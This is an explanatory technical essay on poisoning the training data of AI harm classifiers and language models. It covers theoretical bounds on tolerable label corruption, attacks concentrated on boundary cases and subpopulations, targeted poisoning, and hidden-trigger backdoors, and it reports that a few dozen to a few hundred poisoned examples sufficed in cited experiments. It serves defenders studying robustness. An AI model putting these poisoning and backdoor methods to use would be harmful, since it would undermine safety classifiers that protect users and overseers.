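| Adversarial label noise | 2η | 0.50% | η | 1.00% |

Empirical risk minimization achieves every deterministic figure in the table, but no single method achieves every randomized one. Suppose two thirds of the labels on a request are "harmful". Blanc's proof implies that a method must flag the request at least 75% of the time to have the best error under malicious noise, but at most 67% of the time to have the best error under adversarial label noise. A developer therefore has to choose which attacker to prepare for. The method designed for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, since its error under adversarial label noise is at most 3η/2, which is still lower than the deterministic 2η.

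### From the theorem to a harm classifier

It is tempting to conclude that an attacker with 1% of the training data can always keep a harm classifier below 99% accuracy. The conclusion follows only under certain premises:

1. The hypothesis class contains the correct rule and a rival that differs from it only on certain disputed requests.
2. The attacker knows which requests these are and what their correct label is.
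3. The disputed requests make up at least a share ε of all requests.
4. The disputed requests are copies of a single input, so a deterministic classifier has to treat them all alike.
5. The developer has no information about the correct labels except the training data.

The theorem assumes that the hypothesis class contains both the correct rule and a rival. A fine-tuned language model can learn either label for almost any particular request, so a rival rule nearly always exists. But the class also represents what the developer considers possible before seeing any labels. Servedio describes the correct rule's membership in the class as a promise to the learner, and a developer with a written policy often knows more than that. If the policy classes questions about mixing cleaning products as harmless, the developer can reject a rival rule that labels them harmful without consulting the data.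 The assumption is most plausible for boundary cases, where a written policy leaves room for doubt.

*The attacker knows enough.* The attack in the proof needs far less knowledge than malicious noise allows. The attacker submits the same record every time and never reacts to the learner or to the rest of the data. A user who can only add records could do the same, so the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to Huber contamination as well. The attacker also does not need to know exactly how common the question is, only enough to submit more wrong labels than there are correct ones. If there are 100 correct labels, a method that follows the majority will adopt the wrong label when the attacker submits 120 copies of it, but not when the attacker submits only 80.

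The theorem proves that the target is unreachable under some distribution, which may be the worst possible. A developer faces one particular distribution, under which the target may be easier to reach. A single disputed question is unlikely to make up 1% of requests to a large AI system, but the attacker can combine several. The attacker needs as many records in total for ten questions that each make up 0.1% of requests as for one question that makes up 1%, and the resulting error is the same. The error therefore depends on the combined share of requests that the attacker can bring into doubt.

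The framework also assumes that training examples and future requests come from the same distribution. With AI-written training data, a question may be common in use but rare in training. If it makes up 1% of real requests but 0.1% of the training data, the attacker needs a corruption rate of only about 0.1% to create a tie, and the error in use is still 1%. In such cases the theorem's limit overstates how much corruption the developer can tolerate. Conversely, if a disputed question is overrepresented in the training set, the attacker needs a higher corruption rate to create a tie.

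The difference depends on one heavily repeated input, and Blanc objects to this part of the proof. Blanc argues that in practice there is little reason not to memorize the labels of inputs that occur often, and that without such inputs a deterministic classifier can do almost as well as a randomized one. To make the classifier deterministic, the developer flips the coin once for each disputed request and keeps the result, so that some of these requests are always flagged and the others never are. If no request makes up more than a share p_max of the total, this adds at most an error of order √(p_max ln(1/δ)). A simple variance calculation shows that if a randomized classifier has an error of 1% and no request exceeds 0.01% of the total, the fixed version's error has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points.

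When a repeated input carries each label equally often, a learner cannot tell which label is correct by memorizing the data. A person can decide by reading the input, and one decision is enough to label every exact copy. An attack that relies on identical text is therefore easy to find and correct if the developer looks for repeated inputs with conflicting labels.

The reply to Blanc is that attacks can repeat without using identical text. A jailbreak template may appear thousands of times with a different request inserted each time, and a classifier may respond mainly to the template and give every variant the same label. Blanc's construction would avoid this by flagging about half of the variants, but ordinary training tends to produce classifiers that treat similar texts alike. The variants together then act much like one heavy input. The strength of this reply depends on how much of developers'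 traffic comes from templates and how consistently their classifiers label the variants, both of which developers could measure.

Even if Blanc's objection is completely correct, it raises the limit by less than a factor of two. The tolerable corruption rate for a 1% target error rises from 0.99% to 1.96% under malicious noise, and from 0.50% to 0.67% under nasty noise with an unknown distribution. These higher rates apply only to developers who train with a method like Blanc's, because empirical risk minimization can still choose a rule that is wrong on all the disputed requests.

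The benefit may also be smaller for a harm classifier than the error rate suggests. A user whose request passes half the time has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once in five attempts. Fixing the coin flips in advance prevents this for identical text, but a reworded request may get a different result.

*The limit assumes that the training data are the only evidence.* Developers can usually ask experts to label some examples, and a small trusted set can settle disputes that no amount of suspect data could. Without a trusted set, a developer can still choose which kind of mistake to risk. Flagging every disputed request avoids missing harmful ones but causes false positives if the requests turn out to be harmless. In the example, that could mean wrongly blocking 1% of all requests, twice the increase in false positives that the developers of the first constitutional classifiers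 allowed on WildChat.

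## Corruption concentrated on boundary cases

An attacker does the most damage per record by putting all the corrupted records into one small region of inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, changing 1% of the labels was enough to make the labels on the boundary cases uninformative. The attacker needs to change fewer labels if honest annotators have already mislabelled some of those cases, and more if the rest of the data determines where the boundary is.

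### The corruption rate inside a region

Kearns and Li proved their limit using single disputed inputs. It also applies to a whole region if the hypothesis class contains a rule that mislabels every input in the region and agrees with the correct rule everywhere else.

Let p be the probability that an uncorrupted example falls in the region of boundary cases. Wrong labels there equal correct ones in number when the corruption rate reaches p/2 if the attacker changes labels, or p/(1 + p) if the attacker can only add records.

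With 100,000 examples and p = 2%, there are 2,000 boundary cases. Correct and incorrect labels on these cases tie after an attacker changes 1,000 labels or adds 2,000 mislabelled boundary cases, which make up 1.96% of the enlarged dataset. With slightly more corruption, empirical risk minimization picks the wrong rule. These figures and the similar ones below are calculated from the theorem, not measured in actual attacks.

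Errors on boundary cases barely change overall accuracy. A classifier that gets every boundary case wrong loses 2 percentage points of accuracy, and one that gets half of them wrong loses 1 point. On a test set of 1,000 requests, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 95% by about 0.7 points, so a developer could easily overlook the smaller loss.

The attack depends on wrong labels. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody studied attackers who have a fixed probability of being able to replace each honest example, but only with a correctly labelled one. They proved that such attackers cannot prevent learning if a perfect rule exists and the problem is learnable without an attack. They also found that learning can become impossible if the attacker chooses which honest examples to replace. In the example above, such an attacker could replace all 2,000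 boundary cases with correctly labelled easy ones. This requires a corruption rate of 2%, twice the rate needed when changing labels, and works even if an expert checks every label.

### Honest disagreement

Annotators already mislabel some boundary cases, so an attacker needs to corrupt fewer. If annotators mislabel a share q of the region, the attacker needs to change only a share (1/2 − q)p of the dataset. At q = 20%, 400 of the 2,000 boundary cases are already wrong, and the attacker can produce a tie by changing 600 more. An attacker who adds records instead needs 1,200, compared with 2,000 if the annotators had made no mistakes.

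Only an attacker who can tell which labels are correct can force a tie with 600 changes. Changing 600 boundary labels at random would correct about 120 honest mistakes and leave about 760 wrong labels, well short of a tie. An attacker who picks labels at random still needs 1,000 changes.

Recent safety datasets give a rough idea of how large q is. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes AIMS, a dataset that targets borderline prompts by sampling from the mistakes of a strong harm classifier. When people labelled these prompts again, 27.5% received a different harmful-or-harmless label. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses, or 27.2%. An extra rater judged 57 of the disputed pairs harmful and 86 safe, so neither label could be assumed correct for a disputed pair.

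Disagreement is much lower on less selective data. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people gave the same label to 92.57% of the prompt-response pairs they both judged.

The error rate implied by a 27.5% disagreement rate depends on whether both sets of labels contain errors. If two annotators err independently with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so q is about 16.5%. If the new AIMS labels are all correct, the error rate of the original labels is 27.5%. The table gives the corruption needed for a tie at both error rates, in a dataset of 100,000 examples that includes 2,000 boundary cases.

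| Assumption about honest labels | q | Labels to change | Records to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.4% disagreement, independent errors | 3.9% | 920 | 1,850 |
| 27.5% disagreement, independent errors | 16.5% | 670 | 1,340 |
| 27.5% disagreement, new labels all correct | 27.5% | 450 | 900 |
| Comparisons where the better answer leads by half a point | 38% | 240 | 480 |

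The last row is a prediction from the Bradley-Terry formula about close comparisons, not a measurement. It suggests that reward models are more exposed than harm classifiers in this respect. However, preferring the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm unless the same bias affects many comparisons.

The value of q also depends on why annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined disagreements between language models that labelled a publicly available safety dataset. Some models mistakenly judged the unsafe prompt instead of the response, an error that relabelling can correct. Other disagreements arose because the policy was ambiguous, for example about a response that refuses to answer but shows how to search for the answer. A clearer policy would reduce these. The remaining disagreements involved different values, such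 as different views of sexual content. In those cases, q has no definite meaning until the developer decides which view the classifier should follow.

Shared mistakes make q even harder to estimate, because annotators who all misread a guideline in the same way will rarely disagree. The disagreement rate can therefore be low even when q is high. An attacker might then need to change very few labels, or none.

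### When the rest of the data fixes the boundary

The argument so far assumes that the wrong rule agrees with the correct one everywhere outside the region, but a less flexible hypothesis class may contain no such rule. If every rule that mislabels the region also mislabels at least a share s of the data elsewhere, the uncorrupted records there favour the correct rule. To make the two rules tie, an attacker must then change half of all the labels on which they differ, which is at least a share (p + s)/2 of the dataset.

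A linear classifier with two features, for example, draws a straight line and flags every request on one side. Suppose the 2,000 boundary cases lie just on the harmful side, spread along the whole line, and the other harmful requests are much further away. Moving the line slightly towards the harmful side classifies all 2,000 as harmless and changes no other classification. The attacker needs 1,000 label changes to do this, as before.

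Now suppose the 2,000 cases form a cluster near the middle of the line, with another cluster of 3,000 harmful requests on each side of it, at the same distance from the line. No straight line can put the middle cluster on the harmless side without putting at least one outer cluster there too. A line that misclassifies the middle cluster therefore mislabels at least 5,000 records, so the attacker needs 2,500 changes. If the attacker changes only 1,000 labels in the middle cluster, the correct line disagrees with 1,000 records and the best wrong line with 4,000, so empirical risk minimization keeps the correct line.

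An attacker can also tilt the line. If the data have the same bell-shaped spread in every direction around a point on the line, rotating the line about that point by an angle θ (in radians) changes the labels on a share θ/π of inputs. A rotation of 3.6 degrees changes 2% of labels, so an attacker can make the original and rotated lines tie with 1,000 changes. The affected inputs lie in two wedges that widen away from the centre. The method therefore suits an attacker who wants to cause errors somewhere, but it cannot target an arbitrary group of boundary cases.

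The margin, the distance from the line to the nearest example, also matters. If a wide gap separates harmful from harmless requests, the line can move within the gap without mislabelling anything. If the distribution has no gap, even a slight shift will mislabel small groups of inputs. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, studies a family of such distributions that includes the bell curve, and notes that the limit of ε/(1 + ε) is still the benchmark there. The regularity of these data makes it easier to find a good line efficiently, but the tolerable corruption rate is still only of order ε.

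Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how strongly the rest of the data protects a group. They trained linear classifiers on 1,430 artificial datasets with two features and looked for the smallest number of added records that would make a classifier mislabel half of a chosen group. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest group to attack among those they illustrated took 70 added records for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, attacks took between just over 5% and just under 36% of the number of clean records. Each dataset was split into 16 clusters holding about 6% of the data on average, so the largest attack needed several times as many records as a typical cluster contained.

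Neither a group's size nor its distance from the decision boundary predicted well how many records an attacker had to add to get the group mislabelled. Two groups in the well-separated dataset had similar sizes and distances, and the clean classifier labelled both perfectly, yet one took twice as many added records as the other. The best predictor was how much the loss on the clean data rose when the researchers switched to a rule that mislabelled the group, which corresponds to s in the calculation above. Developers could estimate this increase for their own boundary cases without running an attack, by training a second classifier to mislabel those cases and checking how much worse it does on the rest of the data.

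Rose and colleagues found similar variation in census data when predicting whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. Attacks on two groups of female clerical workers, which differed only in recorded family status, required corrupted records equal to 7% and 2% of the training set. Among selected groups of similar size, those with more opposite labels among similar people tended to require fewer corrupted records. That fits the calculation for honest disagreement, although the number required still varied widely between groups with similar shares of opposite labels. All these figures come from the best attacks the researchers had, and a better attack might need fewer records.

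A fine-tuned language model is far more flexible than a linear classifier, so it can usually mislabel one kind of request without changing how it labels most others. The easier assumption, that s is close to zero, is therefore safer for harm classifiers.

### Rare harmful requests

Corrupting a small share of a dataset's labels can affect a large share of its harmful examples. If 5,000 of 100,000 training examples are harmful, changing the labels of 1,000 harmful examples corrupts 1% of the data but 20% of the harmful class. Real datasets can be more imbalanced. Only 1,535 of the 41,944 pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* are harmful, so changing 1% of all the labels could relabel 27% of the harmful pairs.

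Suppose all 2,000 boundary cases in the worked example are harmful. A classifier that passes them all misses at least 40% of harmful requests, but its overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points and its false positives don't increase. Developers who set the threshold to meet a limit on false positives would not notice the problem unless they separately measured how many harmful requests the classifier missed.

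Agreement rates can mislead in the same way. Two annotators in that study agreed on 92.57% of the pairs they both judged, but one called 161 pairs harmful and the other only 103. At least 58 (36%) of the first annotator's harmful labels therefore had no match from the second.

Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested an attack on a rare class in a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. The attack changed 48 truck labels to "car", affecting 0.5% of the data and about 26% of the training trucks. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

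There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points if the clean model had recognized them. The study also lists its highest corruption rate as 192 changed truck labels, more than the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Dahme also shows, independently of the experiment, that errors on one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data.

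### Oversampling boundary cases

Developers often collect extra boundary cases because ordinary data contain so few. Whether this makes an attack harder depends on where in the process the attacker can corrupt the data.

Suppose the developer raises the number of boundary cases from 2,000 to 10,000 and keeps the total at 100,000. An attacker who edits the finished dataset now needs 5,000 label changes, instead of 1,000, to produce a tie between correct and incorrect labels on the boundary cases. Even if the extra cases are hard enough that annotators mislabel 27.5% of all 10,000, the attacker needs 2,250 changes. Boundary cases still make up 2% of real requests, so the attacker must change more labels to do the same damage.

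Repeating old cases gives no such protection. If the developer uses each of the original 2,000 cases five times, an attacker who changes 1,000 labels beforehand still gets a tie. Giving boundary cases five times the weight in the training loss has the same effect as repeating them.

Selecting more cases from a corrupted pool does not help either. Suppose a pool of a million honest records includes 20,000 boundary cases, and an attacker adds 20,000 mislabelled boundary cases. About half of the boundary cases a developer draws will be mislabelled, whether the developer draws 2,000 or 10,000. The proportion is higher if the selection favours the attacker's records. A developer who selects inputs where the current classifier disagrees with the label will pick out mislabelled records along with the hard ones.

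Oversampling can also concentrate control among fewer annotators. If fifty annotators share the work equally and at random, each labels about 2% of the boundary cases. If the developer instead divides the boundary cases equally among ten specialists, each labels 10% of them. The specialists may make fewer honest mistakes, which makes an attack harder, but one compromised specialist has five times as much influence over the boundary as one compromised annotator in the group of fifty.

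Relabelling oversampled cases seems worthwhile even without an attacker. On the AIMS prompts, new human labels raised the average F1 score on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811 (F1 combines missed harms and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). This gain is small given that over a quarter of the labels changed, which suggests that ordinary labelling differences do much less damage than an attacker could with the same number of changes.

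### Experiments on subpopulations

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced subpopulation poisoning, an attack on one group of similar inputs, and tested it on images, census records and film reviews. They added mislabelled examples in proportion to the size of the target group. At a ratio of 1, there are as many added examples as original ones in the group, which corresponds to the tie at p/(1 + p). At a ratio of 2, wrong labels outnumber correct ones two to one.

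The researchers divided each dataset into 100 clusters of similar inputs and measured how far accuracy fell on new inputs from the same cluster. The table shows the average fall for the five worst-affected clusters tested. For film reviews, they tested only some of the clusters.

| Classifier | Clean training examples | Added at ratio 1 | Fall at ratio 0.5 | Fall at ratio 1 | Fall at ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
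| Objects in images, all layers trained | 25,000 | about 180 (0.7%) | 29 points | 62 points | 63 points |
| Gender in photographs, all layers trained | 7,000 | about 38 (0.5%) | 24 points | 39 points | 43 points |
| Film reviews, all layers trained | 12,500 | about 136 (1.1%) | 4 points | 13 points | 30 points |
| Film reviews, last layers only | 12,500 | about 171 (1.4%) | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |

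Accuracy on other inputs fell much less, by at most 2.9 points on average at a ratio of 1.

A classifier that gave each cluster its majority label would be unaffected at a ratio of 0.5 and completely wrong at a ratio of 2. Jagielski and colleagues proved that no defence that relies on the corrupted data alone can protect such a classifier. With k clusters and n examples, n/k added examples are always enough for the attack, because the smallest cluster has at most n/k examples. Real classifiers lost much of their accuracy on some image clusters even while correct labels outnumbered wrong ones, so ordinary training can fail before the labels tie. However, no cluster fell to zero accuracy at a ratio of 2, and the film-review classifiers were the most resistant. Evidence from outside a cluster apparently still influenced how the classifiers labelled it.

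Filters that remove suspicious training examples gave inconsistent protection. One filter, which repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss, eliminated a 48-point fall in accuracy in one group of photographs. In another group, the fall grew from 24 points to 26, even though the researchers had set the filter to remove exactly as many examples as were bad. Once wrong labels dominate a region, the correctly labelled examples have the highest loss, so the filter discards them. A different filter removed every bad photograph, but it discarded 25.7% of the training set in all, including so much good data that the damage hardly changed.

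*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 similar experiments that changed existing labels instead of adding records. In one task, which is close to harm classification, four language models of different sizes learned to recognize toxic internet comments. The researchers grouped the comments by label and by the identity mentioned. When two thirds of a target group's labels were wrong, the largest model's accuracy on that group fell 45% further, on average, than the smallest model's.

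Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points for the smallest model and by 82 points for a larger one. In large groups, accuracy fell about equally for all the models. The likely explanation is that a larger model can learn a separate rule for a medium-sized group, while a smaller one, like a straight-line classifier, cannot isolate the group and has to treat it like the surrounding data.

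Corruption had little effect on the smallest groups, with an average fall of about 4 points for toxic comments, even though these groups had the fewest labels to corrupt. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalise from the wrong labels to new members of these groups. A calculation based on p therefore probably overstates the danger to very small groups, at least when the groups are defined by topic or identity rather than by how the model represents the inputs.

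## Attacks aimed at single inputs or hidden triggers

An attacker who wants to get one particular request past a harm classifier can use every corrupted training example to target that request. Far more requests are therefore vulnerable to such an attack than the average error rate suggests. An attack that uses a hidden trigger needs even fewer corrupted examples, because honest data never contain the trigger. The attacker has no correct labels to outnumber and only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

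### What a targeted attacker can reach

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses the edits after seeing the target. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure the effect by the *adversarial risk*. Let S be a clean sample of n examples, x a fresh input with correct label y, and A(S) the classifier that training method A produces from S. The adversarial risk of A is the probability, over the draw of S and (x, y), that

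A(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples.

An adversarial risk of 10% means that an attacker could cause an error on any one of 10% of inputs. A single attack may cause errors on fewer than 10%, because the edits that flip one input may not flip another. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that there may be no single set of edits that flips both.

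Instability is the probability that some permitted set of edits to the training data changes the classifier's answer on a new input. Hanneke and colleagues show that the adversarial risk is at least the larger of instability and the error on clean data, and at most their sum. A developer has to keep both low, because a classifier that never flags anything is perfectly stable but misses every harmful input.

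### When a perfect rule exists

If the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule, the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The limits for untargeted attacks, such as η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, have no factor of d.

The factor comes from inputs whose labels give no information about each other. Suppose d is 100 and the class can label 100 particular questions in every possible combination. If η is 0.1% and the developer has 100,000 examples, the attacker can edit 100 of them. Ninety-nine of the questions each make up slightly under 0.2% of requests and the last makes up the remaining 80%, so each of the 99 rarer questions appears a little under 200 times in the training data.

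An attacker who knows which of the 99 questions is the target can relabel half of that question's copies to produce a tie, and any method then gets the question wrong in half of the possible cases. The 99 questions make up nearly 20% of requests, so the adversarial risk is close to 10%, which is dη. An attacker who had to choose the 100 edits before knowing the target could produce a tie on only one question and cause an error of at most 0.2%.

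This calculation ignores chance variation in how often each question appears. Hanneke and colleagues allow for it by making the questions rarer, so that the attacker can usually relabel every copy. They prove a lower bound of dη/32, capped at 1%, which is 0.3% in the example. Their upper bound is 42dη, which exceeds 100% here and is informative only when η is below about 0.024%. They did not try to tighten these constants, and they list the gap as an open problem. The theorem therefore establishes how the risk grows with d and η, but bounds its size only loosely at a given corruption rate.

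A deterministic method is enough to reach the upper bound. It trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their outputs by voting, which can also certify individual predictions.

If an attacker can edit only a fixed number of examples, η and dη both fall as the dataset grows. According to Hanneke and colleagues, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved in 2021 that a suitable method defeats such an attacker given enough data. Collecting more uncorrupted data therefore helps protect ordinary requests from this kind of attack.

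### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, requests that look alike to a classifier can have different correct labels. Chornomaz and colleagues represent each group of look-alike requests as a coin with an unknown bias. The training data are recorded tosses, and the target is one more toss, whose outcome the attacker has already seen. A learner that knew the bias would always predict the more common side. The *excess error* is how much more often the actual learner is wrong than that learner would be.

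With d equally common coins and n tosses in all, each coin has n/d tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the target comes from can spend the whole budget of ηn edits on that coin. The edits then affect a share

ηn / (n/d) = dη

of its tosses. With 100 coins, 100,000 tosses and η = 0.1%, each coin has 1,000 tosses and the attacker can change 100 of them. Corrupting 0.1% of the dataset thus amounts to corrupting 10% of the only data that bear on the target.

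A learner that predicts the majority side does badly against this attacker. Suppose the target coin lands heads 55% of the time, so about 550 of its recorded tosses are heads. If the target toss is heads, the attacker changes 100 heads to tails, and the learner sees about 450 heads and predicts tails. If the target toss is tails, the attacker changes nothing, and the learner predicts heads. The learner is wrong almost every time, whereas someone who knew the bias would be wrong only 45% of the time.

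Any deterministic learner switches from one answer to the other at some point, which an attacker can exploit. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a budget η of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to raise the learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule. When the best rule is little better than guessing, the learner's error is then close to 100%. They also found a deterministic method whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's, plus a term of order dη. This guarantee is useful when the best rule is nearly perfect, but not when it is little better than guessing.

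Randomness helps because the learner's prediction then changes gradually instead of switching at a single point. Suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 5% of the recorded tosses are heads, to 1, when 95% are. The attacker can still shift the recorded share by 10 percentage points, but this changes the chance of a correct answer by only about 11 points. The learner also makes some unnecessary errors on clean data, because it sometimes predicts the less common side, and these add at most another 11 points. The total excess error is at most about 22 points, compared with 55 for the majority rule on the coin above.

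A steeper rise would reduce the errors on clean data but increase the effect of each edit. The best compromise spreads the rise over a range proportional to √(dη), which leaves an excess error of the same order. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this error rate is optimal for every hypothesis class, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, √(dη) is about 32 percentage points. Their exact lower bound is a thirty-sixth of that, or 0.9 points, and their upper bound again exceeds 100%.

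Extending the proof from one coin to many took extra work, because the attacker must fix all the biases before the tosses and a learner might use the other coins to learn about the target. If all 100 coins had the same bias, the learner could pool the 100,000 tosses, and the attacker's 100 edits would again be only 0.1% of the relevant data. In the proof, the attacker prevents pooling by drawing each bias independently at random. Real topics are seldom independent, and a classifier that generalizes well across topics leaves a targeted attacker with less influence.

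The method that achieves the upper bound picks a rule at random from a finite set. The probability of picking a rule falls exponentially with the number of errors it makes on the training data, so a few edits to the data change the probabilities only slightly. A version of the method keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance. More data does not remove the problem if η stays fixed. For every method, there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

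### What d could mean for a neural network

These bounds are arguably uninformative for fine-tuned language models. If d were a billion, dη would be 10 even for an attacker who controlled one example in 100 million, so the upper bound would give no guarantee. The lower bound would apply to a distribution with a billion unrelated inputs, which no classifier could learn from 33,000 examples even if they were all correct.

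Hanneke and colleagues derive their bounds from a more general result that does not contain the VC dimension d, so the objection applies only to the bounds stated in terms of d. With their voting method, the adversarial risk is at most six times the clean error of a model trained on 1/(7η) examples. At η = 0.1%, that is 143 examples. If a fine-tuned language model has a 2% error rate after training on 143 clean examples, voting guarantees an adversarial risk of at most 12%. If its error rate is 20%, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing. A developer with some trusted data could measure this error rate directly.

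This suggests using m times the measured error as an *effective dimension* in place of d, because when the class contains a perfect rule, the best general guarantee for m clean examples is an error of about d/m. A 2% error after 143 examples gives an effective dimension of about 3, however many parameters the model has. The number depends on the requests and on what the model learned in pretraining, and it can change with m. It supports only an upper bound on risk, and only for a developer who uses the voting method, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable an ordinary training run is.

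Tolerance to corrupted data can also be measured separately for each input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/k corrupted examples in a training set of N. An attacker would then need to corrupt about 2% of the data for a request that takes 50 examples to learn, and about 0.02% for a subtle boundary case that takes 5,000. These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the conjecture doesn't specify the constant factor.

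To see why the two quantities should be linked, suppose two possible correct labellings differ on 1% of examples. A learner needs about 100 clean examples to find one that tells them apart, and an attacker can hide the difference by editing about 1% of the data. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple problems, including bell-shaped clusters of equal spread. Their simplest examples cover only learners whose predictions swap when the training labels swap. A language model that has already learned what "harmful" means may not behave this way, which would make it harder to mislead about obvious cases.

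### Why the theorems on average error miss backdoors

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes the model's output when a trigger is present. The *clean mass* p of the triggered inputs is the probability that a clean example contains the trigger, which is practically zero for a well-hidden trigger. Even if the classifier gets every triggered input wrong, its error on clean data rises by at most p. A theorem that guarantees an error below 1% can therefore hold even if a backdoor works every time. Guarantees against targeted poisoning have the same gap, because they assume the target is drawn from the clean distribution.

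The corruption rate needed for a tie, p/(1 + p) for an attacker who adds records, also falls to practically zero. If no honest example contains the trigger, a single corrupted example with the trigger is enough to outnumber them. The attacker still needs enough corrupted examples for the training method to apply the pattern to new inputs, but this requirement is a number of examples rather than a share of the training data.

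Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a theorem of this kind for empirical risk minimization. It applies when honest inputs leave some of the features unused and the trigger activates one of them. If the attacker accepts that the trigger fails on a share ε of inputs, the number of corrupted examples needed is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The amount of honest data does not appear. The expression is the same as for ordinary learning because the attacker is in effect teaching the model a separate task, and the corrupted examples are correct examples of that task. For a class of 100 rules, a 90% success rate and a 5% failure probability, the finite-class formula used earlier for clean data gives 76 examples. That number would be the same for a thousand honest examples or a billion.

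Such an attack requires a hypothesis class that can fit the extra rule while still labelling honest inputs correctly. Manoj and Blum measure this ability by the *memorization capacity*, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the class can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct rule on honest inputs. In the cookery forum example, the capacity is zero because every rudeness score occurs in honest data, so changing the cut-off to misclassify some posts would cause errors on honest ones. If posts also had a second feature that was always zero in honest data, a linear rule could give that feature any weight without affecting honest posts. Large language models can process vast numbers of inputs that no honest user would write, so their memorization capacity is presumably large.

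The theorem does not cover every learner. Manoj and Blum also show that if the trigger changes inputs only slightly, no linear rule with a wide margin can perfectly fit a dataset with enough contamination. A developer who allows only such rules would then see that none of them fits all the data, which is a warning sign.

In other theoretical work, the share of corrupted data still matters a little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a model of a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be for an attack to succeed at a corruption rate η. The required strength is proportional to η^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed during training, and to η^(−1/4) if the neuron can adapt them to the data. With the same number of corrupted examples and 100 times as much honest data, the trigger would have to be 10 times as strong in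 the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of images, weaker triggers also worked on networks that learned their own features than on those with fixed features, at every corruption rate tested.

### How many examples a backdoor takes

The largest test of whether the number of corrupted samples matters more than their share of the training data used language models, not harm classifiers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination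 of settings.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the backdoor needed between 50 and 90 corrupted examples to pass an 80% success rate at all three sizes. In a curve fitted to these results, the required number grows as log log n, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it by only about a quarter. Souly and colleagues caution that many other curves would fit the same data. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, had a bigger effect. Cutting it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

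In one fine-tuning experiment, continued training on about 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the gibberish output as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

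Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on harm classifiers in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to detect requests related to biological harm, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 training examples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 corrupted examples and ran each combination three times. With 32 corrupted examples, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at all three dataset sizes, though the corruption rate fell from 0.4% in the smallest dataset to 0.1% in the largest.

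The researchers then tested a classifier trained on data similar to that used for Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 corrupted examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 harmful test inputs, and with 128 it worked on all 100. The number needed for the trigger to work reliably could be anywhere between 32 and 128, and each result comes from a single training run. The base model and the data both differed from those in the first experiment, so the comparison cannot show why this classifier was harder to corrupt.

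Bowers and colleagues note several limitations. They checked the classifiers' general robustness with fixed sets of attacks. Human red-teamers would adapt their attacks and might notice a weakness that the fixed sets missed. The study tested only one style of trigger and did not examine corruption of the base model's pretraining data. Its largest dataset was only about four times the size of the smallest, a much narrower range than in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

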